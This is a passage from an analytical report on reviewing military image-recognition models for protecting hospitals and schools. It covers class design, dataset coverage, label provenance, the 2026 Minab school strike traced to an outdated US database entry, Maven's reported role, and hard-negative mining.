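In the simplest design, labellers draw boxes only around targets. A hospital in the same photograph is part of the background, like the road and the trees, and training lowers the target score there. The finished model can respond correctly to a hospital only by leaving it unmarked. This design saves labelling work because nobody has to find out which buildings are hospitals. But nobody can count the hospitals without searching the images again, and the model's output cannot show that there is a clinic beside the barracks.

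A dataset can instead give hospitals a class of their own. The model then computes a score for each class, and the scores often add up to 1. A building might get 0.55 for "military", 0.40 for "hospital" and 0.05 for "other". A model with only a target class might also give it 0.55, and with a threshold of 0.5 both models would mark it as a target. Only the model with a hospital class would show that "hospital" had the second-highest score. The armed forces could then require staff to check records of medical facilities whenever the hospital score exceeds some low level, even if the military score is higher. This would be one way to apply the legal presumption in cases of doubt.

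*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined decision-support system of this kind. Its catalogue of objects includes schools, hospitals, power plants and bridges, and links each to the rules of engagement. In one scenario, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and the system alerts the operator that the vehicle is not an eligible target because of the school. A model that treated schools as background couldn't support that answer. However, the scenario is only an illustration and doesn't measure how often the software would recognise the school. Its writers also have an interest in such systems, since they work for the defence company Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

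A third possibility is to keep the hospital labels in the dataset but merge hospitals into the background for training. Reviewers can then count the hospitals and measure the false positive rate for them, without anyone training a model to find hospitals. The model still can't be used to warn of a hospital near a target.

Whichever design the developers chose, the reviewer should read the class definitions, not just their names. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, distributes an army image database for target recognition whose "targets" include people and civilian vehicles as well as foreign military vehicles. "Target" there seems to mean anything that an algorithm should find. An object can also fit two classes when the dataset allows it only one label. For example, a military hospital inside a base is both a military facility and a hospital. The law protects it, but a labeller could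 reasonably choose either class.

### Separate classes in Functional Map of the World

The public satellite dataset *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea of how well models can recognise hospitals from above. It contains 1,047,691 images from 207 countries and territories, with boxes around buildings and other sites in 62 categories, including hospitals, educational institutions, places of worship and military facilities. A 63rd category, "false detection", is for content that belongs to none of the others.

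Each model had to assign a category to each box. Christie and colleagues compared models that used only images, models that used both images and metadata, and one that used only metadata. The metadata included location, time, camera and sun angles, and the size of the box. They scored each category by F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

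| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Educational institution | 0.16 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Place of worship | 0.36 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.60–0.66 |
| False detection | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84–0.85 |

The F1 score for hospitals was 0.46, well below the best model's average of a little over 0.73 across the 62 categories. If precision and recall were equal, the model missed more than half of the hospitals, and more than half of its hospital labels were wrong. The F1 score doesn't show what the model mistook hospitals for, which is what matters for distinction. A reviewer fears that the model will label a hospital as a military facility, whereas labelling it as an office block may be harmless. To check for this, the reviewer needs a confusion matrix, a table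 that shows how often the model assigned objects from each category to each of the others.

The metadata column shows that a model given no images scored 0.43 for military facilities, so location, box size and similar clues must predict that category fairly well in this dataset. A model that uses these clues may partly be learning where the collectors found military sites. Christie and colleagues checked whether metadata did more than exploit such patterns by removing the test cases that the metadata-only model had solved. Metadata still helped, but it raised the average F1 by only about 0.01.

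Geographic coverage is very uneven. The dataset has 18,750 image sequences from the United States, 1,735 from Ukraine, 1,224 from Syria, 132 from Sudan, 35 from Afghanistan and 19 from the Palestinian territories. These totals span all categories, so the 19 sequences from the Palestinian territories can't include an example of each. The million images contain only about 133,000 distinct boxes, because the satellites photographed most sites repeatedly and the dataset stores images in pairs.

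The team's site selection may also have favoured easy examples. They took candidate locations from maps and asked online workers to confirm that the object was visible. Their search found 1,938 suitable wind farms in the United States, but the workers rejected many, probably because a thin tower is hard to see from directly above. Improvised clinics would probably drop out of a dataset in the same way, leaving the hospitals that people recognise most easily. Testing a model on those hospitals would make it look better than it is.

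The false detection category does not fill this gap. Christie and colleagues included it partly to keep a model from relying on metadata alone when two boxes in one image had different labels. A tented clinic and a patch of empty ground could both belong in the category, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing about the clinic from a good score for the category as a whole.

These results date from 2017 and don't show what current models can do. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial comparison on different data. It tested seven configurations of pretrained models on 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure. The best configuration scored an average F1 of 57.9%, against 39.2% for a small model without pretraining. Its F1 was 85.3% on airports, but scores for many types of power facility were between 27.5% and 46.2%. The images are much coarser, with pixels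 ten metres across, and the dataset has no hospital or school class, so the scores don't directly measure how well models recognise hospitals.

The reviewer should ask which classes the developers dropped and why. Guthrie and colleagues dropped wind farms and port terminals from their results because each had only three examples, and water works because their design varies too much between regions. These choices are sensible in a benchmark, but dropping classes for the same reasons in a weapons review could remove improvised clinics, which are both rare and varied.

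### A test that merges civilian and military vehicles

Developers can also merge classes that the law keeps apart. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public object detectors work on military footage without special training. The researchers tested eight families of models on 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, and ordinary cars and vans. Because the public models had learned civilian categories, the researchers merged all wheeled and tracked vehicles into one class, "vehicle".

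The main measure was average precision, which averages a model's precision over different levels of recall. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes was at least half of their combined area. The best model scored 29.3%. It did better on footage from the ground (29.7%) than from the air (18.7%). Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best air score to 27.1% but made the models worse on ground footage. No model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air.

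Even a perfect score would not show that a model can distinguish military targets from protected people and objects, because labelling every tank and every ambulance a "vehicle" would count as correct. Objects365, one of the public training datasets, has an ambulance class, but the researchers mapped it to "vehicle" along with the other vehicle classes. Soldiers and civilians are likewise all labelled "person". Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that a human operator would have to assess the threat from whatever the model detects, and that they didn't intend the models for operational use.

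The study is more useful for showing what models fail to see. The low scores on aerial imagery suggest that these detectors would miss or misplace many people and vehicles, which is a reason not to treat an empty screen as evidence that no civilians are present. But the merged scores can't show whether the models missed cars more often than tanks. They may also exaggerate the failures a little, because a predicted box that left out a tank's gun barrel sometimes overlapped too little with the labelled box to count as a match.

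The study also confounds viewpoint with place, because all the air footage came from a military site in France and all the ground footage from a test facility in Norway. The difference between 18.7% and 29.7% could therefore partly reflect snow, terrain or the choice of vehicles. A table with separate totals for viewpoint and place would hide this, because it would show plenty of air footage and plenty of footage from Norway without showing that the two don't overlap. Reviewers who receive such a test should ask for the original, finer labels. If these still exist, the supplier can score civilian and military vehicles separately without filming anything new.

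### The costs of a hospital class

A model that can report hospitals may make its users too confident. If it finds 60% of the 40 hospitals in the invented town, it misses 16, and an officer might take the lack of a hospital mark on one of those as evidence that it isn't a hospital. A mark is a useful reason to stop and check, but its absence should be given very little weight unless tests have shown that the model misses almost no hospitals of that kind.

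Collecting the examples also intrudes on civilians' privacy. SIPRI warns that the more closely a dataset fits a place, the more information developers must gather about the people there. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that more data makes a system more accurate, since large datasets often reproduce noise and bias. It also notes that national data protection laws often exempt military processing.

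How much the data reveals about people depends on the object. A satellite photograph of a large hospital with a public address reveals little about anyone. To establish that a private house is serving as a clinic, someone may have to watch who goes in, track phones or question neighbours, which creates a record of where wounded people go. The coverage check creates pressure to collect such records because improvised clinics have the lowest counts. Images that medical organisations consent to provide, or staged examples, might be better than surveillance, although staged clinics may not look much like real ones.

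An armed force could also use a hospital detector to find hospitals and attack them. Devitt and colleagues cite *New York Times* investigations which found that Russia and Syria had intentionally attacked medical facilities. A detector would add little risk for large hospitals, because an attacker can find them on a map. Christie and colleagues also published their trained models, so some ability to classify hospitals has been openly available since 2017. The added risk is mostly to clinics whose staff are trying to stay hidden, which seems a good reason to restrict a clinic class more tightly than a general hospital class. For example, a system might report a clinic only when it is close to a proposed target, instead of mapping every clinic in the town.

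### Recognising emblems instead of buildings

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make a narrower proposal, which they call "minimally-just" AI. People choose the target as usual, and the weapon checks for protected symbols, protected locations and signals of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, it aborts the strike. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with designs in which a machine reasons about everything the law permits, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Minimally-just AI can only prevent attacks, so a false alarm stops a strike but does not create a new target. Galliott and Scholz accept that adding it to a weapon would require an Article 36 review, and they suggest making it a recommended standard in such reviews.

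One objection is that fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which is illegal, and that checking sites with the Red Cross could expose it. Someone could also alter an emblem so that software no longer recognises it. In one experiment with stop signs, small alterations made a model misread every sign, but a second team found that a different kind of model, which first locates the sign in the scene, still recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz rely on the second result while calling for more research. That result dates from 2017, so it doesn't show how well today's models would handle altered signs or attacks designed against them.

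The larger problem is that the emblem may be missing or invisible. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* that operators often launch weapons from too far away to see a painted emblem. They propose that hospitals transmit a radar signal. A weapon that received it would locate the hospital, look up its position in a database of protected sites, query a radio tag at the hospital and break off the attack if the tag replied. If the weapon couldn't reach the database, a person might have to decide whether to break off. Small clinics are the least likely to have this equipment, and the scheme works only if attackers install the receivers and respect the signal.

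Attackers have also struck hospitals that had given them their locations. According to Devitt and colleagues, these include the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital that US forces hit in Afghanistan in 2015 and several that the Saudi-led coalition hit in Yemen. The hospitals displayed a red crescent sign, but the attackers mistook them for military targets, often in short-notice operations. A weapon that checked a stored list of protected sites might have prevented some of these attacks. It would not help where planners had already wrongly decided that a known hospital was a target, because they would then expect to see the emblem. In a later chapter, *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of their own proposal.

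Emblems matter for the coverage check even if the weapon has no emblem detector. If every hospital in the training data has a red cross on its roof, a model may learn to rely on the cross, as the model in the earlier example relied on snow. The reviewer should therefore count hospitals with and without a visible emblem separately for each sensor.

The Red Cross's planned digital emblem will not solve this problem because it puts no mark on a building that a camera could detect. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the ICRC, explain that it would identify the computer systems and data of medical and humanitarian services, so that people conducting cyber operations can recognise and spare them. The emblem was also unfinished when the ICRC began an operational phase in July 2026. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), only a prototype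 existed, and it still needed testing, standardisation and validation. The technical requirements in *Digital Emblems*, by Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), were also still a draft that month.

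## Checking where the labels came from and whether they are still true

Counting the hospitals and schools in a dataset is only useful if the labels are right. Each label records what somebody believed about a place on some date, and training treats that belief as fact. A reviewer needs to know who believed it, on what evidence, and whether it was still true when the sensor took the picture. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how much can depend on whether a record is current. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and a United States database still classed it as military years after it became a school.

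### How people make labels, and what goes wrong

The cheapest way to label satellite images is to copy the labels from a map. Developers take a list of mapped locations, cut out the image at each one and give it the map's category. This covers large areas quickly, but the category may describe a building's original purpose, its owner or simply what a volunteer entered. The map point may also be slightly off, so that the garage next to a hospital is labelled "hospital".

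Intelligence records can include facts that photographs don't show, such as which unit occupies a building. But analysts usually compile them to keep track of possible targets, and may have more reason to add a building than to recheck one they have already classified. An entry can easily stay in the records after the building's use has changed. If the evidence is secret, the reviewer may not be able to find out how old it is.

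Annotators who look at the images can spot a playground that the map and the intelligence record both omit, but they have to infer use from appearance. If their instructions describe barracks as long blocks around a fenced yard, they will label some hospitals as barracks, and the model will learn the same rule. Agreement between two annotators shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but it doesn't establish that the label is true.

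Many projects combine these methods. Functional Map of the World, for example, had online workers confirm mapped sites. This check catches misplaced points, but a worker who sees a former barracks that still looks like one will probably confirm the old label.

Some errors affect many buildings at once. An analyst may draw one outline around a naval base and label everything inside it "military". If two of the 20 buildings inside are homes and one is a clinic, that single decision produces three wrong labels, all on civilian buildings next to military ones. A reviewer can look for this by checking whether neighbouring buildings share the same source entry and date.

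Labellers also miss real targets, which then sit unlabelled among the negatives. Training lowers the model's score for these objects, so it misses targets. The missing labels can also put civilians at risk. During hard-negative mining, developers count each unlabelled launcher as a false alarm. Once they have found a few of these errors, they may start to dismiss other false alarms as unlabelled targets, when some could be clinics. The reviewer should ask what evidence the developers had each time they dismissed a false alarm.

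### What wrong labels do to a model

The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on where the errors fall. Consider a group of buildings that look alike to the model, and let *q* be the share of them that carry the label "target". If the model gives them all the score *s*, the average penalty under the scheme described earlier is

−*q* ln(*s*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*),

which is smallest when *s* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of similar buildings that people labelled as targets, whether or not they were right.

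Suppose an invented dataset has 2,000 civilian buildings, including 100 schools in former barracks, and 60 of the 2,000 wrongly carry the label "target". If the errors fall evenly, about 3% of each kind of building has the wrong label. Scores settle near 0.03, and with a threshold of 0.5 the model marks none of them. If all 60 errors fall on the converted schools, those schools score about 0.6 and the model marks every one. The overall label error rate is 3% in both cases. (The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell the mislabelled schools from the others and has not memorised individual images, which large networks can do.)

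Experiments show that models can tolerate many random labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and the models they trained still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Random errors largely cancel because the right label for each digit remains more common than any single wrong one. This is fairly reassuring about annotators' careless clicks, but much less so about an outdated database, which mislabels one kind of building in the same way each time.

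Wrong labels in the test data are harder to notice. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used public datasets with an algorithm and asked people to check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong, and found that correcting labels could change which of two models scored higher. Most of those datasets cover everyday things that an annotator can judge directly. It is often harder to judge whether a building is in military use, so a targeting dataset could well have a higher error rate.

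If the training and test labels came from the same outdated source, the test may not reveal the source's errors at all. Suppose the source missed all 100 conversions to schools. The model marks the schools as targets, and the test counts each mark as correct. Recall looks excellent, and the false positive rate for converted schools can't be calculated because none of them are labeled as schools.

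### Sampling and rechecking the labels

Few reviewers could recheck every label, so they need a sample that the supplier did not pick. The reviewer first settles on one version of the dataset and lists the separate places in it, since forty images of one school may all carry the same mistake. The reviewer then groups the places by category, source and age of evidence, and draws at random from each group. Small groups where errors would be dangerous, such as old military labels and civilian buildings close to a base, should have a larger share of their places checked.

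Two people then classify each sampled place independently, without seeing the existing label. They should use evidence from outside the source that produced the label, because someone who re-examines the same old photograph will tend to repeat the original error. This evidence can come from recent imagery, health and education ministry lists, business directories or a school's own website. The checkers must be allowed to answer "cannot determine", because otherwise they will guess when they are unsure, and their guesses will look like confirmations.

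The figures below are invented and show a possible result for 10,000 places.

| Group of labels | Places | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military, evidence under a year old | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Military, older evidence | 400 | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| Civilian, near a military site | 600 | 100 | 4 | 24 |
| Civilian, elsewhere | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 |
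| All | 10,000 | 400 | 21 | about 174 |

Roughly one in seven of the older military labels is wrong, even though the overall error rate is about 1.7%, which a supplier could reasonably call good. Correcting only the 15 errors found among the older military labels would leave about 45 others, so it makes sense to recheck all 400 places or remove them from the data.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the error rate. If the checkers find one error in 100 places, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to a little over 5%. If they find no errors in a random sample of *n* places, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 60 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 5%, and showing that it is probably below 1% takes a clean sample of about 300.

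### What a provenance record should hold

Labels are much easier to recheck if each one comes with a record of its origin. The best-known proposal for documenting datasets is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). In it, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions about its purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, suitable uses and maintainer. One question is whether anyone will update the dataset to correct labelling errors.

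A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, which is useful but too coarse for a weapons review. A reviewer cannot use a statement such as "labels come from maps and government records" to find the labels that came from a particular outdated list. The reviewer needs a short record for each label, or at least for each place. The example in the last column is invented.

| Field | What it should hold | Example for one building |
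|---|---|---|
| Source | The list, map or report, and whether it describes this building or a larger site | Naval facilities list, one entry for the whole compound |
| Dates | When the sensor took the image, when someone gathered the evidence and when someone assigned the label | Image 2025, evidence 2014, label 2025 |
| Annotator | Who assigned the label and which instructions they followed | Contractor 14, third version of the guide |
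| Evidence for military use | The observation or report that supports the label | None specific to this building |
| Expiry date | When the label lapses unless someone rechecks it | 2015 |

The label in this example is recent, but the evidence for it is eleven years older than the image and concerns the compound, not the building. A reviewer who asked only when the team built the dataset might miss this. A training label has to be true on the day the sensor took the image. A 2014 photograph of a working barracks remains a correct example of a barracks even if children have classes there now, but evidence from 2014 is weak support for the label on a 2025 photograph. An entry on a target list has to meet a stricter standard, because it must be true on the day of the attack.

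Labels have no obvious correct lifetime. A runway rarely becomes something else within a year, whereas an armed group may use a rented office for a week. Whatever period developers choose, they should change an expired label to "unknown", not "civilian", and leave the image out of both training and testing until someone has checked it. On a target list, expiry should block the entry from use. A warning that staff can dismiss is a weaker measure, as the events at Minab suggest.

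### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), in a building that had once been part of it. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images that show a wall between the building and the base by mid-2015 and painted murals by 2018. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* adds that watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened and a sports field had appeared on the asphalt. The school had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

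From a distance, the site could still look like a single installation. An analysis of satellite images and maps in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* places the school within the same walled compound as the base. NPR (2026) reported that a clinic also lay within the base perimeter, behind its own wall. A single label for the whole compound would wrongly group the school and clinic with the base.

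On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, teachers at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Many pupils were still at the school when missiles hit the compound. Reuters counted at least seven buildings struck, including the school, and found no other strikes within five kilometres between that day and 2 March. This suggests that the attackers had chosen these buildings. Four of the five munitions experts who watched a video of one impact nearby thought the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

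The death tolls vary. Iranian state media settled on 168, and the Iranian Red Crescent gave 175. Some accounts, including one in Egypt Independent, say state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total to 156, which included a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. Airwars's figure is probably the best minimum because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name instead of relying on the official list.

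### The database entry, the note and the old imagery

The New York Times, citing people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" labelled the school building as a military target when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Accounts differ on what kind of target. Newser's *Outdated Data May Be Behind US Strike on School*, which summarizes Washington Post reporting, says the building was listed as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says it was classified as a naval facility. If the factory account is correct, the label may have been wrong from the start, not just out of date.

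In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people developing targets did not know that the building was a school.

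The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The US Government Accountability Office had already criticised the system in 2020. After US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of faulty intelligence, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

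The pictures used, which are separate from the database entry, were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. That would date them to about 2019, when the dividing wall had stood for several years and the murals were already visible from above. So their age probably doesn't explain the error by itself. Either nobody checked the pictures to see whether the site was still military, or somebody did and the answer wasn't acted on.

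Further checks existed but did not stop the strike. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone began it for this strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders bypassed them for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike. The military's no-strike lists of protected sites were also out of date. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that work on updating them stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

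Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. As Just Security notes, the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were lawful targets, so the dispute is about the school building. The public evidence favours Human Rights Watch's conclusion. The duty to verify requires only what is practicable, but a recent satellite image and an internet search seem well within the means of a force attacking a fixed building it had selected in advance. A complete legal judgement would also depend on what the individual officers knew and checked.

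### The reported role of Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day.

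This does not establish that Maven or Claude proposed the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from the first weeks after the attack, describes the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and says it probably came from a list the US had built over decades. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting the target. Both accounts are early, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings on what Maven contributed.

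None of these reports attributes the strike to an image classifier that mistook a school for a base. Semafor mentions computer vision as a later check. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers would normally look over the targets and send any with anomalies for further analysis by image recognition software. If the reviewers noticed nothing odd about the school, that software may never have examined it.

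Maven may still have mattered in other ways. A platform that speeds up targeting tenfold leaves less time to check each entry unless the number of checkers also grows. It may also make an old entry look current by displaying it beside live information. Both effects are plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show whether either occurred at Minab.

### What the United States has acknowledged

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by 5 March that US forces were probably responsible. President Trump nevertheless suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, and said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official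 admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted findings to the command in April, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine years-old mistakes. Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November midterm elections, although the report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the database therefore comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts agree on the main point, that outdated information was involved, but the details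 could change.

### Changes to targeting procedure

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report of September 2026, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

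These changes address the right problem, because comparing the database entry with the school's website or business listing would have revealed an obvious conflict. But Maven cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst resolves a conflict inside Maven and nobody changes the original entry, the same error can return through another system, much as the 2019 note stayed in the tool where the analyst wrote it. Flags also have to stop people from going ahead. CNN's sources described a platform that already issued warnings before the strike, so a reviewer should ask who can override the new ones, how often they do, and whether they must give a reason.

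### Why better hard negatives cannot repair a false record

Training models on more schools that look like barracks would not have changed the database entry in the Minab case. Such examples might help a model give a converted school a low score, but a target that comes from a list may reach a commander without anyone running a recognition model on the building.

A false record can also corrupt the hard negatives. If developers had taken labels from the same database, an image of the Minab school would have entered the dataset as a positive example. Hard-negative mining would not have found the mistake, because it searches only images without target labels. The false label would push the model to score schools higher as targets. Training on enough correctly labelled schools from elsewhere might outweigh that effect, but a test that used the same label would then count the model's correct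 answer on the Minab school as a missed target.

A well-trained model could still help find entries that need checking. Suppose a target list has 1,000 entries, 20 of them false, and the model flags 15 of the false entries and 10% of the true ones. Staff would have 113 flags to check, and about one in eight would reveal a real error. Checking 113 buildings is well worth the effort if it removes 15 civilian ones from a target list, but people who find nothing seven times out of eight may start to dismiss the flags. Five false entries would also remain unflagged, and officers could become more confident in them because the model had not flagged them.

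When someone establishes that a building has become a school, the correction should reach the official database and everything copied from it, including the target lists, the no-strike list and any training or test set that used the old label. Provenance records make it practical to correct the training and test sets, because developers can search for every label with the same source entry. They can then retrain the model and repeat the tests that relied on those labels.

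## Judging the hard negatives

A model trained on correctly labelled data with thousands of civilian buildings can still confuse hospitals with barracks. Much depends on which civilian buildings the developers used as negatives and how many of them look like targets. Developers can collect look-alikes from a model's errors, choose them by hand or make synthetic ones. The reviewer has to judge whether the look-alikes resemble the protected objects in the area of use, and whether training on them improved the model.

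### Why random negatives teach little

In the invented town, 40 of the 9,900 civilian buildings are hospitals, or about 0.4%. If developers drew 1,000 civilian buildings at random as negatives, they would get about four hospitals on average, and one or two such draws in a hundred would contain none. If the town has only two buildings of some kind, about four draws in five would contain neither.

Most of the other 996 buildings are houses and shops that look nothing like barracks. The model soon scores them near zero, after which they have almost no effect on training. Wang, Ma and Wu (2026) chose their negatives deliberately in *Breakout-picker*, a study of damaged rock in boreholes, because random background is easy to classify and does little to improve a model.

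Four hospitals don't have much effect either. Suppose the training set also contains 100 barracks, and the model cannot yet tell hospitals from barracks. It learns to give buildings that look alike a score equal to the share of them that people labelled as targets, here 100/104, or 0.96, so it marks all four hospitals as targets. The total penalty on the 104 buildings is then about 17, which is the most that learning the difference could remove. With 200 hospitals instead of four, the total would be about 191, so learning the difference could reduce the penalty by about eleven times as much. A large network can also remove the penalty of 17 by memorising the four hospital photographs, which doesn't help it recognise other hospitals.

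### How hard-negative mining works

To mine hard negatives, developers first train the model on targets and random negatives. They then run it on images that they believe contain no targets, so everything it marks as a target should be a false alarm. People check each mark by hand in case an image did contain a real target. The developers add the confirmed false alarms to the training set as negatives and retrain the model. They repeat the cycle, preferably on fresh images, until new rounds produce few false alarms.

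The method is older than modern neural networks. Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio, who called it bootstrapping, used it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 to train a face detector. Nobody could assemble a representative sample of everything that is not a face, so they ran the detector on pictures without faces and trained it on the regions it wrongly marked as faces. In 2016 Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick moved the selection into the training program with online hard example mining, which computes the penalty for every candidate region in the current images and updates the model using only the regions with the largest penalties. This is much faster than stopping to collect errors, but nobody looks at the selected examples.

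Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps all the examples and gives the easy ones less weight. Let *p* be the score that the model gives to the correct answer, which is *s* for a target and 1 − *s* for a non-target. The penalty is

−(1 − *p*)^γ ln(*p*),

where γ controls how strongly the formula discounts easy examples. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary penalty. If γ is 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, while one with *p* = 0.1 gets 0.9², or 0.81. The ordinary penalty for the hard example is about 22 times that for the easy one, and focal loss raises the ratio to about 1,770.

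A hospital with a target score of 0.9 has *p* = 0.1, so it keeps most of its weight. A real rocket launcher mislabelled as civilian does too, because the formula treats hard examples and wrong labels the same way. Focal loss also adds no photographs, so if the dataset has four hospitals, the model still trains on only four, however much weight they get.

### What one pass over the town yields

The model in the invented town produces about 105 false alarms, six of them hospitals. Hospitals are therefore 5.7% of the mined examples, about fourteen times their 0.4% share of the civilian buildings. But collecting 100 hospital pictures at this rate would take about 17 such towns, and probably more, because the model should make fewer of these errors after each round.

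The other 99 or so false alarms might be warehouses and office blocks. A supplier could truthfully claim to have trained the model on thousands of hard negatives even if very few were the kinds of protected object that most worry the reviewer. It makes sense to ask for a count of the mined examples by kind, as for the whole dataset.

Mining also cannot find anything that is missing from the pool. If the pool contains no improvised clinics, the developers could run twenty rounds without learning that the model would mark one as a target. A falling number of false alarms shows only that the model has improved on the pool, so the reviewer should run the coverage check on the pool as well.

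Testing the retrained model on the same town can be misleading. All six hospitals that the old model got wrong are now in the training set. The new model may have memorised those six photographs and learned nothing else about hospitals, yet a test on the same 40 hospitals could show the error rate falling from 15% to zero. The test needs hospitals that the developers used neither for training nor for mining.

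### Mined, chosen and synthetic look-alikes

Liao and Yin (2026), in *CCDNet*, compared several sources of negatives for a training step they added, which pushes apart the model's internal descriptions of targets and negatives. Their system detects small, faint objects in infrared images, for purposes such as rescue at sea, and often confuses them with similar spots in the background. The last column below converts their precision figures into false alarms.

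| Source of the extra negatives | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.89% | 90.98% | 12.5 |
| Random background | 89.09% | 91.75% | 12.2 |
| Regions most similar to the target | 89.74% | 91.66% | 11.4 |
| The model's own less confident detections | 92.08% | 92.64% | 8.6 |

Random negatives made almost no difference to precision. Mined negatives cut false alarms by about 31%, and the model also found slightly more targets. The size of the gain is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Liao and Yin report a precision of 89.98% for the system without mined negatives, which would make the reduction in false alarms about 23%. They also report one figure per variant, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

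The most similar regions did worse than the mined ones, which is a little surprising. Liao and Yin suspect that training only on very hard negatives makes the task too difficult. If so, a supplier that advertises only the hardest possible examples hasn't necessarily made the best choice.

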